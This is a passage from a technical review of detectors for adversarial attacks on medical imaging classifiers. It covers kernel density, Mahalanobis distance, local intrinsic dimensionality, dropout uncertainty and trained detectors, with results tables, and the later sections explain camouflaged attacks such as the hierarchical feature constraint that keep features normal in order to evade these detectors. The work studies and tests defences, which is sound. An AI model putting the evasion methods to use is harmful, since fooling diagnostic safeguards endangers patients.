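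A Gaussian model also needs many clean images. The covariance matrix of 1,024 features has 524,800 different entries, and a model with too few images fits their accidental patterns. If the features were Gaussian and λ were zero, the squared distances of the n training images would average d, but those of new clean images would average (n + 1)d / (n − d − 2). Li and Zhu had about 78,000 training X-rays, so new clean images would score only about 1.3% higher than the training images. Yao and colleagues had about 2,900 fundus images for 2,048 penultimate features, so new clean images would score more than three times as high as the training images, and a threshold set on the training images would reject nearly all of them. Yao and colleagues avoid this by setting up the final decision on separate images, but a hospital with a small archive could easily set its threshold on the training images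 by mistake.

Li and Zhu argue that one Gaussian is enough because medical images are highly standardised in position and exposure. They also show a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the features in which the clean X-rays form one cloud, but this is weak evidence because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than overall shape. If the features of two diagnoses were well separated, the mean of a single Gaussian would lie in the empty space between them, and an attacked image there would score as perfectly typical. *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* (2020) addresses this by fitting a mixture of several Gaussians to each class, again using only clean images.

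Mohandas and Manwani (2023), in *Features Normalisation and Standardisation (FNS)*, keep the single Gaussian but rescale the features first, and they credit this with a large improvement. Standardisation usually means subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The covariance matrix already corrects for scale, so standardising changes the ranking of images only through λ. The improvement must therefore come from λ, from the normalisation step, which they do not define, or from some other difference between the experiments.

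Li and Zhu tested two other models of clean features. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features. Outliers usually end up alone after fewer splits than images in crowded regions. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the clean features and rejects whatever falls outside. Neither model assumes that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, but both did worse than the Gaussian model on these X-rays.

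### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues object that density measures can miss how an image's neighbours are arranged. They construct a normal and an attacked point with the same kernel density (0.92) and the same average distance to their neighbours (0.19), but local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the attacked one.

LID measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the distance from an image. Among points spread evenly along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in m dimensions it multiplies the number by 2ᵐ. If F(r) is the share of images within distance r, the LID is the value that r · F′(r) / F(r) approaches as r shrinks to zero. In practice, a detector estimates it from the distances r₁ to rₖ of the k nearest neighbours:

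LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

With neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms of each distance divided by the largest are −1.39, −0.69 and 0. Their average is −0.69, and the LID is about 1.4. With neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4, the average is −0.14 and the LID is about 7.1. The farthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases, but in the second case the other neighbours are almost as far away, as they would be in a space of many dimensions.

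Ma, Li and colleagues expect attacked images to have a high LID because clean images differ in a limited number of ways and therefore lie near a surface with few dimensions. An attack can change every pixel separately, which is very likely to push the image off that surface. The image's neighbours then come from several such surfaces and together span more dimensions.

An outlier can have a high LID simply because it is far from a cluster, which makes it almost equally far from all the cluster's members. For example, distances of 100, 101 and 102 give a LID of about 101, whatever the true dimension of the cluster. The high scores of attacked medical images may therefore result as much from their distance from clean images as from the geometry that Ma, Li and colleagues describe.

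Searching a whole training set for neighbours in every layer would be slow, so they draw a random batch of 100 clean images and use the nearest 20 or 30. These neighbours are only loosely "local", since they make up at least a fifth of the batch. The same scan can also get a different score with a different batch. In their experiments, batches of 1,000 improved detection further but took more computation.

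The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector computes a score for every layer, on the expectation that attacks leave traces in all of them. For one network with 12 main layers, this gave 26 scores per image, because auxiliary operations such as pooling were counted separately. The attacks became distinguishable only in the last few layers.

These scores all depend on the perturbation disturbing the features of the classifier under attack. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found LID ineffective when the attacker had computed the perturbation on a different network.

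### Uncertainty from dropout

Feinman and colleagues proposed a second score for attacked images that lie too close to the clean ones for kernel density to notice. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen features so that a network does not depend too heavily on any of them. They leave dropout on after training, run the same image through the network T = 50 times and measure how much the predictions ŷ vary:

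U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷᵢᵀŷᵢ − [(1/T) Σ ŷᵢ]ᵀ[(1/T) Σ ŷᵢ]

For a classifier with two classes, this uncertainty is twice the variance of either class's probability across the runs. If four runs give a probability of disease of 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, the uncertainty is 0.13. If they give 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.98, the uncertainty is 0.00005. Researchers call the measure Bayesian uncertainty because, under certain conditions, a network with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, which averages over many possible networks.

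The uncertainty score works for images near the boundary between two classes, where losing a few features can change the diagnosis. It fails for attacks that continue well past the boundary, because the wrong diagnosis becomes very stable there. On CIFAR-10, only 4% of the images from a long BIM attack had higher uncertainty than their originals, compared with at least 74% for the other attacks. Attacks that go this far also move features into empty regions, so Feinman and colleagues combine uncertainty with kernel density.

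The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the need for dropout as a drastic limitation, because many networks do without it. Ma and colleagues' medical classifiers do have a dropout layer. Yao and colleagues switch off 30% of the penultimate features and measure how much the class scores vary, instead of the probabilities. Probabilities level off near 0 and 1, but scores do not, so very large features can produce widely varying scores while the probability hardly moves. An overshooting attack could therefore look certain when the detector measures probabilities but uncertain when it measures scores.

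### Learning from attacked images

The most direct approach is to train a second model to tell clean images from attacked ones. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attach a small neural network to one layer of the classifier. After training the classifier as usual, they freeze its weights and make an attacked copy of every training image. They then train the small network on equal numbers of clean and attacked images to output the probability that an image is adversarial. Yao and colleagues train such a network on each layer and add the outputs.

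A support vector machine (SVM) is a simpler model of the same kind. *SafetyNet* (2017) gives the version that the medical studies adapted:

f(c) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ · exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

The function f is close to a kernel density with signed terms. Each training example cᵢ contributes more the nearer it is to the new image c, and the sign of its term, yᵢ, is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. Training adjusts the constant b and the weights αᵢ so that the sign of f separates the two groups as well as possible.

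*SafetyNet* replaces each feature with a code that records only which thresholds the feature exceeds. With one threshold at 0.5, the features 0.2, 1.7 and 0 become 0, 1 and 0. This is meant to deprive an attacker of a gradient, since a small change in a feature usually leaves the code unchanged. However, a code with one threshold cannot distinguish an ordinary value of 3 from an extreme value of 6, and extreme values are often the clearest trace of an attack. Ma and colleagues use coded features for their SVM, while Yao and colleagues say they trained theirs on the penultimate features.

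Ma and colleagues also train a random forest on the uncoded features. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no comparisons, such as whether feature 17 exceeds 2.1. The trees differ because each trains on a random part of the data. The score is the share of trees that classify the image as adversarial.

Trained detectors require no assumption about the shape of the clean features, and they can ignore harmless variation that a model of clean images might flag. But they learn the traces of particular attacks and can miss others. In the earlier example, normal images lie around A = 3 and B = 2. Suppose all the attacked images in training lie around A = 6 and B = 0.3. A detector could separate the two groups perfectly by flagging every image with A above 4.5. It would then miss a different attack that reaches the same diagnosis with A = 2.3 and B = 0, although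 a Mahalanobis distance would flag that attack if B rarely falls that low in clean images. Feinman and colleagues object to Metzen and colleagues' method because nobody knows how much of the range of possible attacks a training set covers.

### How a distance becomes a trained detector

Mahalanobis distance and LID resemble the models of clean images in that their means, covariances and neighbours all come from clean images. Both usually produce one score per layer, and scores from different layers are not comparable. A squared distance of 500 may be ordinary in a layer with 512 features and extreme in one with 64. Some layers may also be useless. Lee and colleagues found that early layers often separated clean from abnormal images better than the final features did, so using only the last layer would discard useful information.

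They and Ma, Li and colleagues therefore use logistic regression to choose a weight for each layer. It computes the probability of an attack from the layer scores s₁ to s_L as

P(attack) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + α₁s₁ + … + α_L s_L)))

and fits the constant a and the weights α to examples of clean and attacked images. From that point on, the detector depends on attacks. If the training attacks disturb only the late layers, the early layers get weights near zero, and a new attack that shows up only in the early layers passes. Lee and colleagues regard these near-zero weights as an advantage, because they stop useless layers from spoiling the result. Nor does anything force the weights to have the expected sign. If two layers usually rise together, the regression may give one of them the opposite sign, so that a more abnormal value there makes the image look less suspicious.

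Lee and colleagues report that weights fitted to FGSM also work for more complex attacks such as BIM and CW. All these attacks optimise only the classifier's output, so the result is weak evidence that the weights would work against attacks that also control the features.

Logistic regression has much less effect on a detector with a single score, such as kernel density, because it can only keep or reverse the ranking of the images. A reversal can still ruin the detector, as Ma, Li and colleagues found with dropout uncertainty on CIFAR-10. Their detector had an AUC of 97% against long BIM attacks when trained on those attacks, but only 3% when trained on FGSM. Attacked images have high uncertainty under FGSM and low uncertainty under long BIM attacks, so the detector trained on FGSM usually ranked BIM images as less likely to be attacked than clean ones.

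### What each detector needs

The table describes each detector as its developers or the medical studies normally use it.

| Detector | Layers | Attacked images | Diagnosis labels | Work for each new scan | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Penultimate | Only to tune σ, if at all | Yes | Distances to the training images of the predicted class | Attacked features reach a crowded region of the new class |
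| Li and Zhu's Gaussian | Penultimate | No | No | One calculation with a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix | Clean features form separate clusters, or there are too few clean images |
| Mahalanobis distance | All | To weight the layers | Yes, if each class has its own mean | One such calculation per class and layer | As for the Gaussian; also attacks that show up only in layers with little weight |
| LID | All | To weight the layers | No | Distances to about 100 clean images in each layer | Attacked images have normally spaced neighbours |
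| Dropout uncertainty | Final output | To learn which direction is suspicious, if the developer doesn't assume it | No | About 50 runs | The attack makes the wrong diagnosis stable |
| SVM or random forest | Penultimate | Yes | No | Comparison with stored examples, or a set of decision trees | A new attack leaves different traces |
| Small neural networks | One or all | Yes | No | A short extra network per layer | A new attack leaves different traces |

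Computation rarely limits these detectors. Even the 50 runs for dropout uncertainty take little computation if dropout affects only the penultimate features, because the earlier layers then need to run only once. Attacked images are also easy to obtain, since anyone with the classifier's parameters can generate thousands of them.

Clean images are harder to obtain in sufficient numbers. Kernel density estimation needs enough of them in each class to fill the gaps between the density spikes around individual images, which is difficult for a rare diagnosis. Estimating a covariance matrix requires many more images than there are features. LID can be computed with 100 images at a time, but fitting the layer weights still requires a larger set of clean and attacked images.

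Every method in the table also needs access to the classifier's internal features. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program and receives only its final answers cannot add such a detector itself, so the vendor would have to build one in or expose the features.

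## How well detectors catch attacks that ignore them

Several of these detectors score almost perfectly on medical images when the attacker doesn't try to evade them. Ma and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, from white-box attacks on their classifiers for fundus images, chest X-rays and skin photographs. Later results on cancer scans are mostly similar, but some detectors in that work miss many attacks when the perturbation is small. Researchers have tested detectors much less on attacks that alter a lesion or regenerate the whole image, or on newer kinds of classifier.

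### Four detectors and four attacks

Ma and colleagues trained each detector on one attack and tested it on new images under the same attack. The table shows the AUC in percent. The random forest uses the uncoded penultimate features, and the SVM uses the coded ones.

| Images | Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundus | Kernel density | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
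| Fundus | LID | 94.2 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Fundus | Random forest | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fundus | SVM | 98.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Chest X-ray | Kernel density | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Chest X-ray | LID | 78.4 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 96.7 |
| Chest X-ray | Random forest | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Chest X-ray | SVM | 87.6 | 96.4 | 92.1 | 99.2 |
| Skin | Kernel density | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
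| Skin | LID | 64.8 | 95.4 | 92.7 | 95.9 |
| Skin | Random forest | 98.7 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| Skin | SVM | 86.5 | 89.3 | 95.5 | 93.9 |

Kernel density's AUC never fell below 99.3%, which guarantees that it catches at least 93% of attacks when it flags one clean image in ten (TPR@90). This bound follows from the AUC being the average detection rate over all false alarm rates. The detection rate can't exceed TPR@90 at false alarm rates up to 10%, and it can't exceed 100% above that, so the AUC is at most 0.1 × TPR@90 + 0.9. If a clinic could accept only one false alarm per hundred clean images, the same AUC would guarantee a detection rate of only about 30%, although the real rate could be much higher.

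LID did worst, especially against the single-step attack FGSM. Its AUC of 64.8% on skin photographs is not far above guessing. Part of the reason may be that many of these attacks failed, and missing a failed attack does no harm. At a budget of 1/255, FGSM lowered the skin classifier's accuracy from 87.6% to 30.0%, so roughly a third of the images originally classified correctly kept the right diagnosis. On chest X-rays, however, FGSM at the same budget left an accuracy of only 1.9%, and LID's AUC was still only 78.4%. Ma and colleagues don't give the budget for their detection tests, but if it was also 1/255, nearly all the X-ray attacks that LID missed had changed the diagnosis.

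Kernel density detected the attacks from the penultimate layer alone, so they did leave clear traces. LID has to weight the scores from every layer, which is difficult with at most 426 skin photographs for training. But a shortage of images can't explain the poor result on chest X-rays, where up to 6,706 were available.

The skin results are also imprecise because the test set had just 107 photographs. Ma and colleagues attacked only the ones the classifier got right, which would be about 94 at its accuracy of 87.6%. Even a detector that caught all 94 attacks could have a true miss rate as high as about 3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. The fundus results are much more precise because that test set had 2,129 images.

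For everyday photographs, Ma and colleagues cite AUCs often below 80% against attacks such as FGSM and BIM. Those figures come from earlier papers that used other networks and small images, so the gap between everyday and medical images doesn't measure the effect of medical content alone.

### Attacks the detector has not seen

A hospital can't know which attack it will face, so Ma and colleagues trained detectors on FGSM or PGD and tested them on the other three attacks. Every AUC was 100%. But they trained and tested on the same underlying images, including those they had set aside for testing in the main experiment, so the detectors had already been trained on every clean test image with the label "clean". A random forest or an SVM can partly memorise its training data, so it can easily give those images low suspicion scores.

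The scores suggest that this overlap mattered. The detectors in this test used coded features according to the text, but uncoded ones according to the table's caption. If the text is right, a detector trained on FGSM scored 100% on PGD attacks on skin photographs, whereas a detector trained on PGD itself had scored only 95.5% on new images. Training on the wrong attack should not give a better result than training on the right one, so the familiar images probably helped. If the caption is right, the improvement is only from 99.5% to 100%, but the overlap is still there. The experiment suggests that the four attacks leave similar traces in the same image, but it doesn't measure how well a detector would transfer to new patients.

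Mohandas and Manwani fit a single Gaussian to rescaled features from clean chest X-rays. Their detector trains on no attacks, so the question of transfer from one attack to another doesn't arise. They report an F1 score of 100% against FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM, a variant of BIM that carries over part of the earlier gradients to keep its direction steady. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are attacked) and recall (the share of attacked images that are flagged), so a score of 100% means no false alarms and no misses. Without the rescaling, the scores were 88.5% against FGSM and about 92% against the others.

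This perfect score doesn't fit their description of the threshold, which should let 95% of clean training images pass. If 5% of clean test images also failed, and the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, F1 could not exceed 97.6% even if the detector caught every attack. They write that the detector finds all attacked images "with a proper threshold value", so they may have chosen the threshold after seeing the scores. Their result is good evidence that the scores can separate clean from attacked images, but only for one network and one dataset, at a perturbation size ε that they don't state.

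### Small perturbations on cancer scans

In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) examined how detection depends on perturbation size. They used 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, 1,696 lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI. For each kind of scan, a VGG16 network classified images by whether they showed a malignancy. The team trained five detectors on clean images and BIM attacks, then tested them on new images attacked with FGSM, PGD and BIM.

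None of the five detectors uses the features of the attacked VGG16, so the results are only indirect evidence about detectors that use the classifier's own features. Two of the five are complete networks, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, which learn to recognise attacked images from the pixels. The other three apply logistic regression, a random forest or an SVM to features that a separate DenseNet-121 computes. A hospital could run such a detector without access to the classifier's internals, although it would still need attacked images for training.

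The table shows the detectors' accuracy in percent under BIM. Half of the test images were clean and half attacked, so guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | CT, ε = 0.004 | CT, 0.008 | Mammogram, 0.004 | Mammogram, 0.008 | MRI, 0.004 | MRI, 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 88.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 75.8 | 91.7 |
| Logistic regression | 87.6 | 92.3 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 87.0 | 95.3 |
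| SVM | 86.9 | 91.4 | 68.7 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 84.1 |
| Random forest | 81.2 | 89.1 | 61.7 | 75.9 | 70.9 | 97.9 |

Joel and colleagues conclude that the two complete networks are the most consistent detectors, which is true for CT scans and mammograms but not for MRI, where logistic regression beat both networks under all three attacks at ε = 0.004. The ResNet-50 also transferred poorly on MRI, with an accuracy of only 73.3% against FGSM, but it reached at least 99.3% against FGSM and PGD on CT scans and mammograms. Because the test images were new, these results are better evidence about transfer than Ma and colleagues' experiment.

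Accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so it can make a poor detector look acceptable. On MRI at ε = 0.008, the random forest scored 97.9% and the SVM 84.1%. Each score was the same under all three attacks, probably because both detectors caught every attack and their only errors were false alarms. If so, the random forest flagged about 4% of clean scans and the SVM about 32%. The clean scans are the same at every budget, so these rates can be used to estimate detection at ε = 0.004. By this estimate, the random forest caught only about 46% of BIM attacks, while the SVM caught about 94% but flagged nearly a third of clean scans.

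At a perturbation budget of ε = 0.004, attacks that escape detection still change diagnoses, although Joel and colleagues argue that such small perturbations are less likely to. PGD lowered the classifiers' accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on MRI. For each kind of scan, the two accuracies add up to about 100%, as they would if the attack reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. An attack computed from the classifier's own answer would do this, although the formula in the article uses the true diagnosis. BIM had the same effect at this budget. Nearly every attacked MRI scan that the random forest missed therefore had a reversed diagnosis.

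The argument may hold for these classifiers at smaller budgets. Checking it would require the share of attacked images that both change the diagnosis and pass the detector, but the article reports only the two accuracies separately. Other classifiers fail at much smaller perturbations. BIM reduced Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray classifier to 1.6% accuracy at 0.3/255, less than a third of 0.004. Training a detector on smaller perturbations helps it find them, but Joel and colleagues report that the detector stops learning well when the differences become too faint.

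They also measured how much the ResNet-50 detector improves diagnosis on an equal mix of clean images and BIM attacks with ε = 0.004. They removed the flagged images and counted any clean ones among them as errors. The table compares the results with those of adversarial training, in percent.

| Images | No defence | Detection | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 50.6 | 75.6 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
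| Mammogram | 50.2 | 76.4 | 66.6 | 70.4 |
| MRI | 50.0 | 74.1 | 87.9 | 80.0 |

The measure favours detection, because a correctly flagged scan drops out of the calculation, while an adversarially trained classifier has to diagnose it. On mammograms, the detector made no mistakes, so the last column is the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy on clean images. This was 70.4%, compared with 76.4% for the ordinary classifier, so adversarial training lowered accuracy by six percentage points. The attacks may also have been easier for the adversarially trained classifier to withstand, because Joel and colleagues seem to have used the same attacked images throughout, which means that they computed the attacks against the original classifier.

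### Attacks on the lesion

Ma and colleagues attribute the abnormal features to attacks that disturb areas outside the lesion. They suggest that an attack on the diseased region itself might produce features that look normal. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, present an attack that changes only the lesion. One network marks the lesion, and a second network generates a perturbation for the marked pixels. The second network trains to minimise

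L = −L_adv − L_CAM + 0.5 · L_LBP

L_adv is the classifier's loss on the attacked image, and L_CAM is the change in its Grad-CAM map. L_LBP is the change in local texture, measured by comparing codes that record whether each of a pixel's eight neighbours is at least as bright as the pixel. Minimising L pushes L_adv and L_CAM up and L_LBP down.

Li and colleagues computed attacks on one of four networks and tried them on the others and on an ensemble of all four. In a skin task with seven classes, LatAtk changed 54.8% of diagnoses on average, compared with 23.0% for PGD. Most of LatAtk's advantage disappeared when they regrouped the skin diseases as benign or malignant, with averages of 37.4% for LatAtk and 34.1% for PGD. On retinal images with five grades of disease, LatAtk succeeded in 90.3% of cases and PGD in 79.2%.

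It is unclear how visible LatAtk's changes are, because Li and colleagues give the perturbation budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, or about 3 and about 26 of 256 intensity levels. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) criticises judging attacks by their success rate alone because this ignores perturbation strength and image quality, and LatAtk is a good example of the problem.

Li and colleagues didn't test any detector, but a feature-based one might well catch LatAtk, because the attack restricts which pixels change but doesn't restrict the resulting features. It even rewards moving the classifier's attention away from the lesion, which Ma and colleagues think is why attacked images stand out. The changes to retinal images may also not stay within the lesions, since the network that marks lesions was trained on skin photographs.

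### Regenerated X-rays

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) regenerates the X-ray instead of adding a perturbation to its pixels. The attack uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text by removing noise. It compresses the original X-ray, adds noise and reconstructs the picture, guided by a short prompt. One word in the prompt is a placeholder without a fixed meaning. The attack adjusts the network that turns the prompt into numbers until the classifier misdiagnoses the reconstructed X-ray. It then keeps the successful version that is closest to the original.

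There is no limit on the change to each pixel, so ε doesn't apply. Pal and colleagues instead measure structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. Their altered X-rays average 0.91, compared with 0.81 for their PGD images and 0.52 for FGSM.

The diffusion study measured the damage by the classifier's own AUC, the chance that it gives a diseased X-ray a higher probability of disease than a healthy one. For atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), the diffusion attack lowered the AUC from 79.3% to 38.9% with a DenseNet, from 75.6% to 56.5% with a ResNet and from 67.8% to 40.3% with an EfficientNet. PGD lowered the ResNet's AUC only to 74.5%, even though its perturbations were visible. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, white-box PGD at 1/255 brought the AUC to zero on chest X-rays. The PGD attack in the diffusion study was therefore probably badly tuned, and the finding that diffusion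 is the stronger attack needs to be checked against a better-tuned PGD attack.

Pal and colleagues then tried several defences on a task with many diseases, apparently using the EfficientNet. Its AUC on clean images was 79.9%. These are its AUCs under attack, in percent:

| Defence | FGSM | PGD | CW | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 49.6 | 50.8 | 44.4 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 53.6 | 51.2 | 51.2 | 45.8 |
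| JPEG compression | 52.5 | 53.3 | 52.5 | 46.5 |
| Adversarial training, 50% attacked images | 56.8 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 49.4 |
| Adversarial training, 75% attacked images | 58.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |

Smoothing and compression, which remove fine noise, helped very little against any of the attacks. Adversarial training did better, but even when 75% of the training images were attacked, the classifier was only slightly better than guessing on regenerated X-rays. Some of the drop in performance may not come from the attack, because compressing and reconstructing an X-ray can itself destroy detail. Regenerating the same X-rays with an ordinary prompt would test this, but Pal and colleagues report no such control.

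When the clinician reviewed the regenerated X-rays, their interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of images in the atelectasis task and 73.8% in the multi-disease task, a figure that appears only in the abstract. The attack therefore changed what the clinician saw in about a quarter of the multi-disease images, so the classifier's new answer may sometimes have been a reasonable reading of a changed image. Pal and colleagues don't say how many images the review covered. They call it an initial assessment and recommend repeating it with several radiologists.

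They didn't test a feature-based detector either, and the result would be hard to predict. The generator uses what it has learned about real images, which could keep the features closer to normal than a calculated noise pattern does. But every attacked X-ray has been compressed and reconstructed in the same way, which could also leave a trace. If so, a detector might also flag X-rays that someone had regenerated without any attack.

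### Transformers and medical foundation models

All the detection results above come from convolutional networks, such as ResNet, VGG and DenseNet. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. Hospitals may also come to use foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets and can be used for many tasks. Detection results for medical versions of either are hard to find. *Protego* (2025) offers a detector for vision transformers, but not specifically for medical ones.

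Recent work on medical transformers focuses on attacks and adversarial training. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), a vision transformer for skin images did worse under attack than ResNet-50 and VGG16, and adversarial training raised its accuracy on attacked images from 27.6% to 90.0%. *Robustness of SEViT and MedViTV2 Models Under MI-FGSM Attacks* (Akıncı Hazır and Ayas, 2025) examines how adversarial training affects two medical models under a momentum attack.

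*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a detector for radiology that disturbs the image and compares the predictions. The method needs no training and doesn't depend on a particular network's features. The paper claims very high detection rates. It also claims that attackers cannot craft an adaptive attack against the method, which is a much stronger claim than success against ordinary attacks.

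Some of the theory should carry over to transformers. If a transformer chooses between two diagnoses by applying a softmax to a weighted sum of its penultimate features, the gradient with respect to those features has a fixed direction, as in a ResNet. Researchers would need new measurements of how far an attack can move those features and how widely they vary among clean scans.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in text, differ more from the classifiers in these experiments. *When Background Matters* (2026) reports an attack that transfers to such models, with a success score of 0.408 on GPT-5 compared with 0.225 for the best earlier method. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) attacks only the image-processing part of the medical model LLaVA-Med, without using the question, the answer or any gradient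 from the language part. Attacks are usually expected to produce abnormal features because they optimise only the final output, but attacks like this one don't optimise the final output.

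## Attacks that hide among normal features

A camouflaged attack perturbs an image to produce the wrong diagnosis while keeping the classifier's features close to those of clean images. Yao and colleagues built such an attack for medical images, the hierarchical feature constraint (HFC). It evaded detectors that had caught nearly every ordinary attack on the same scans.

### Matching another image

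The idea is older than its medical use. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered one everyday photograph so that its features copied those of another, which they called the guide. Their attack ignores the class scores and minimises the distance between the two sets of features in one chosen layer:

minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(g)‖², with no pixel changing by more than δ

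Here x′ is the altered photograph, g is the guide and φ gives the features. The test used 100 random pairs on a network called CaffeNet, targeting the penultimate layer and changing pixels by at most 10 of 255 intensity levels. The network assigned 95% of the altered photographs to the guide's class and none to their original class.

In 71% of cases, the altered photograph had the same three nearest neighbours in the feature space as its guide, the image whose features it copied. Under a Gaussian model of the guide's surroundings, the altered photographs also looked like ordinary neighbours, but images from attacks that optimised the class did not. Ordinary attacks therefore produce abnormal features because of what they optimise, and an attacker can fool a network without producing such features.

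The attack copied the guide's features much better in deep layers than in early ones. On average, it reduced the distance to the guide to 12% of its original value in the penultimate layer, but only to 66% in the second convolutional layer. A detector that uses early layers might therefore still have caught it. The method also often failed on the penultimate layer of a network fine-tuned on a narrow set of photographs, and developers usually make medical classifiers by fine-tuning too. Yao and colleagues add that two patients' scans differ in background and lesions, so a small perturbation can hardly make one match the other in every layer.

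*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes an attack that can move a layer's features towards any chosen list of values, even one that doesn't come from a real image.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) designed attacks to evade specific detectors. Against Feinman and colleagues' kernel density score, they added a penalty for low density that disappears once the image's density reaches the median for training images. The attack succeeded on handwritten digits, but the average perturbation grew from 2.05 to 3.81 in Euclidean distance, which people can begin to notice. They didn't need the penalty on CIFAR-10, because 80% of images attacked without it already had a higher density than their originals. They also defeated Metzen and colleagues' neural detector on CIFAR-10, with perturbations that were 34% larger but still invisible.

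### Aiming for a cluster of clean images

HFC replaces the single guide image with a statistical description of many clean ones. For each layer, the attacker fits a Gaussian mixture, which is a set of bell-shaped clusters, to the features of clean images from the class that the classifier is supposed to choose. The attack then minimises

loss + ½ · (λ₁D₁² + … + λ_L D_L²)

The first term is the ordinary classification loss for the wrong diagnosis. Each Dₗ is the Mahalanobis distance between the image's features in layer l and the most probable cluster, and λₗ is that layer's weight.

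The two-feature classifier from the section on unusual features shows how the terms interact. The image starts at A = 0.4 and B = 3.0, and normal images of the wrong class lie around A = 3 and B = 2. Suppose both features have a variance of 0.25 within that cluster and are uncorrelated, and the penalty has a weight of 1. At the start, the gradient of the classification loss is (−1.8, 0.9) and that of the penalty is (−10.4, 4.0). To lower either term, the attack has to raise A and lower B. The two terms don't conflict at this stage, because features typical of a disease are also features that the classifier diagnoses as that disease.

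The two terms push the features in different directions only after they have passed the cluster. At A = 5.8 and B = 0.3, where an ordinary attack might end up, the classification gradient is practically zero because the classifier already gives the wrong class a probability of almost 100%. The penalty's gradient is (11.2, −6.8), so the attack moves the features back toward the cluster. The penalty also distinguishes between features that give the same diagnosis with the same confidence. The points (3.1, 1.6) and (2.3, 0) both give the wrong class a probability of 99%, but their squared distances from the cluster are 0.7 and 18.

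The fixed-direction theorem still describes the classification loss, but that loss alone no longer determines the final features. Real attackers can only edit pixels, so they cannot control the features as freely as in this example. However, the stress test showed that medical features are easy to move, which lets an ordinary attack push them far outside the normal range and a camouflaged attack bring them back inside it.

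### Nearly the Mahalanobis detector's own score

The Mahalanobis detector that Yao and colleagues tested scores an image in each layer by its squared distance from the mean of the training images. HFC's D² uses the same formula, but with the mean and covariance of a cluster instead of the whole training set. HFC also sums the D² values across layers with weights chosen in advance, while the detector learns its weights from examples.

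An attack that lowers the HFC penalty therefore lowers nearly the same numbers that the detector uses. Yao and colleagues assume the attacker knows the classifier's parameters but nothing about the detector, yet against this detector the attacker has nearly the same advantage as one who knows its formula. The same probably applies to Li and Zhu's single-Gaussian detector, which ranks images by Mahalanobis distance, but the experiments didn't include it.

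Kernel density, LID and the trained detectors compute something else, so their results are better evidence of whether camouflage works against a detector the attacker hasn't anticipated.

### Results on three kinds of scan

Yao and colleagues tested HFC on 3,663 fundus images with or without diabetic retinopathy, 5,863 chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, and their 1,486 CT volumes of brain haemorrhages. They trained a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 on each set of 2D images, and a ResNet-18 on the CT volumes.

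Yao and colleagues had a fifth of each dataset available for the detectors. They discarded the images that the classifier got wrong, then used 70% of the rest to build the detectors and 30% to test them. That leaves roughly 220 fundus images, 320 X-rays and 75 CT volumes for testing.

The table gives Yao and colleagues' results, in percent, for BIM against the ResNet-50 at ε = 1/256. The first number in each cell is for BIM alone and the second is for BIM with HFC.

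| Detector | Fundus, AUC | Fundus, TPR@90 | Chest X-ray, AUC | Chest X-ray, TPR@90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.0 → 74.2 | 96.8 → 20.5 | 100 → 73.1 | 100 → 6.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.6 → 6.4 | 99.5 → 0.0 | 100 → 0.0 | 100 → 0.0 |
| LID | 99.8 → 78.3 | 100 → 40.6 | 100 → 48.6 | 100 → 1.8 |
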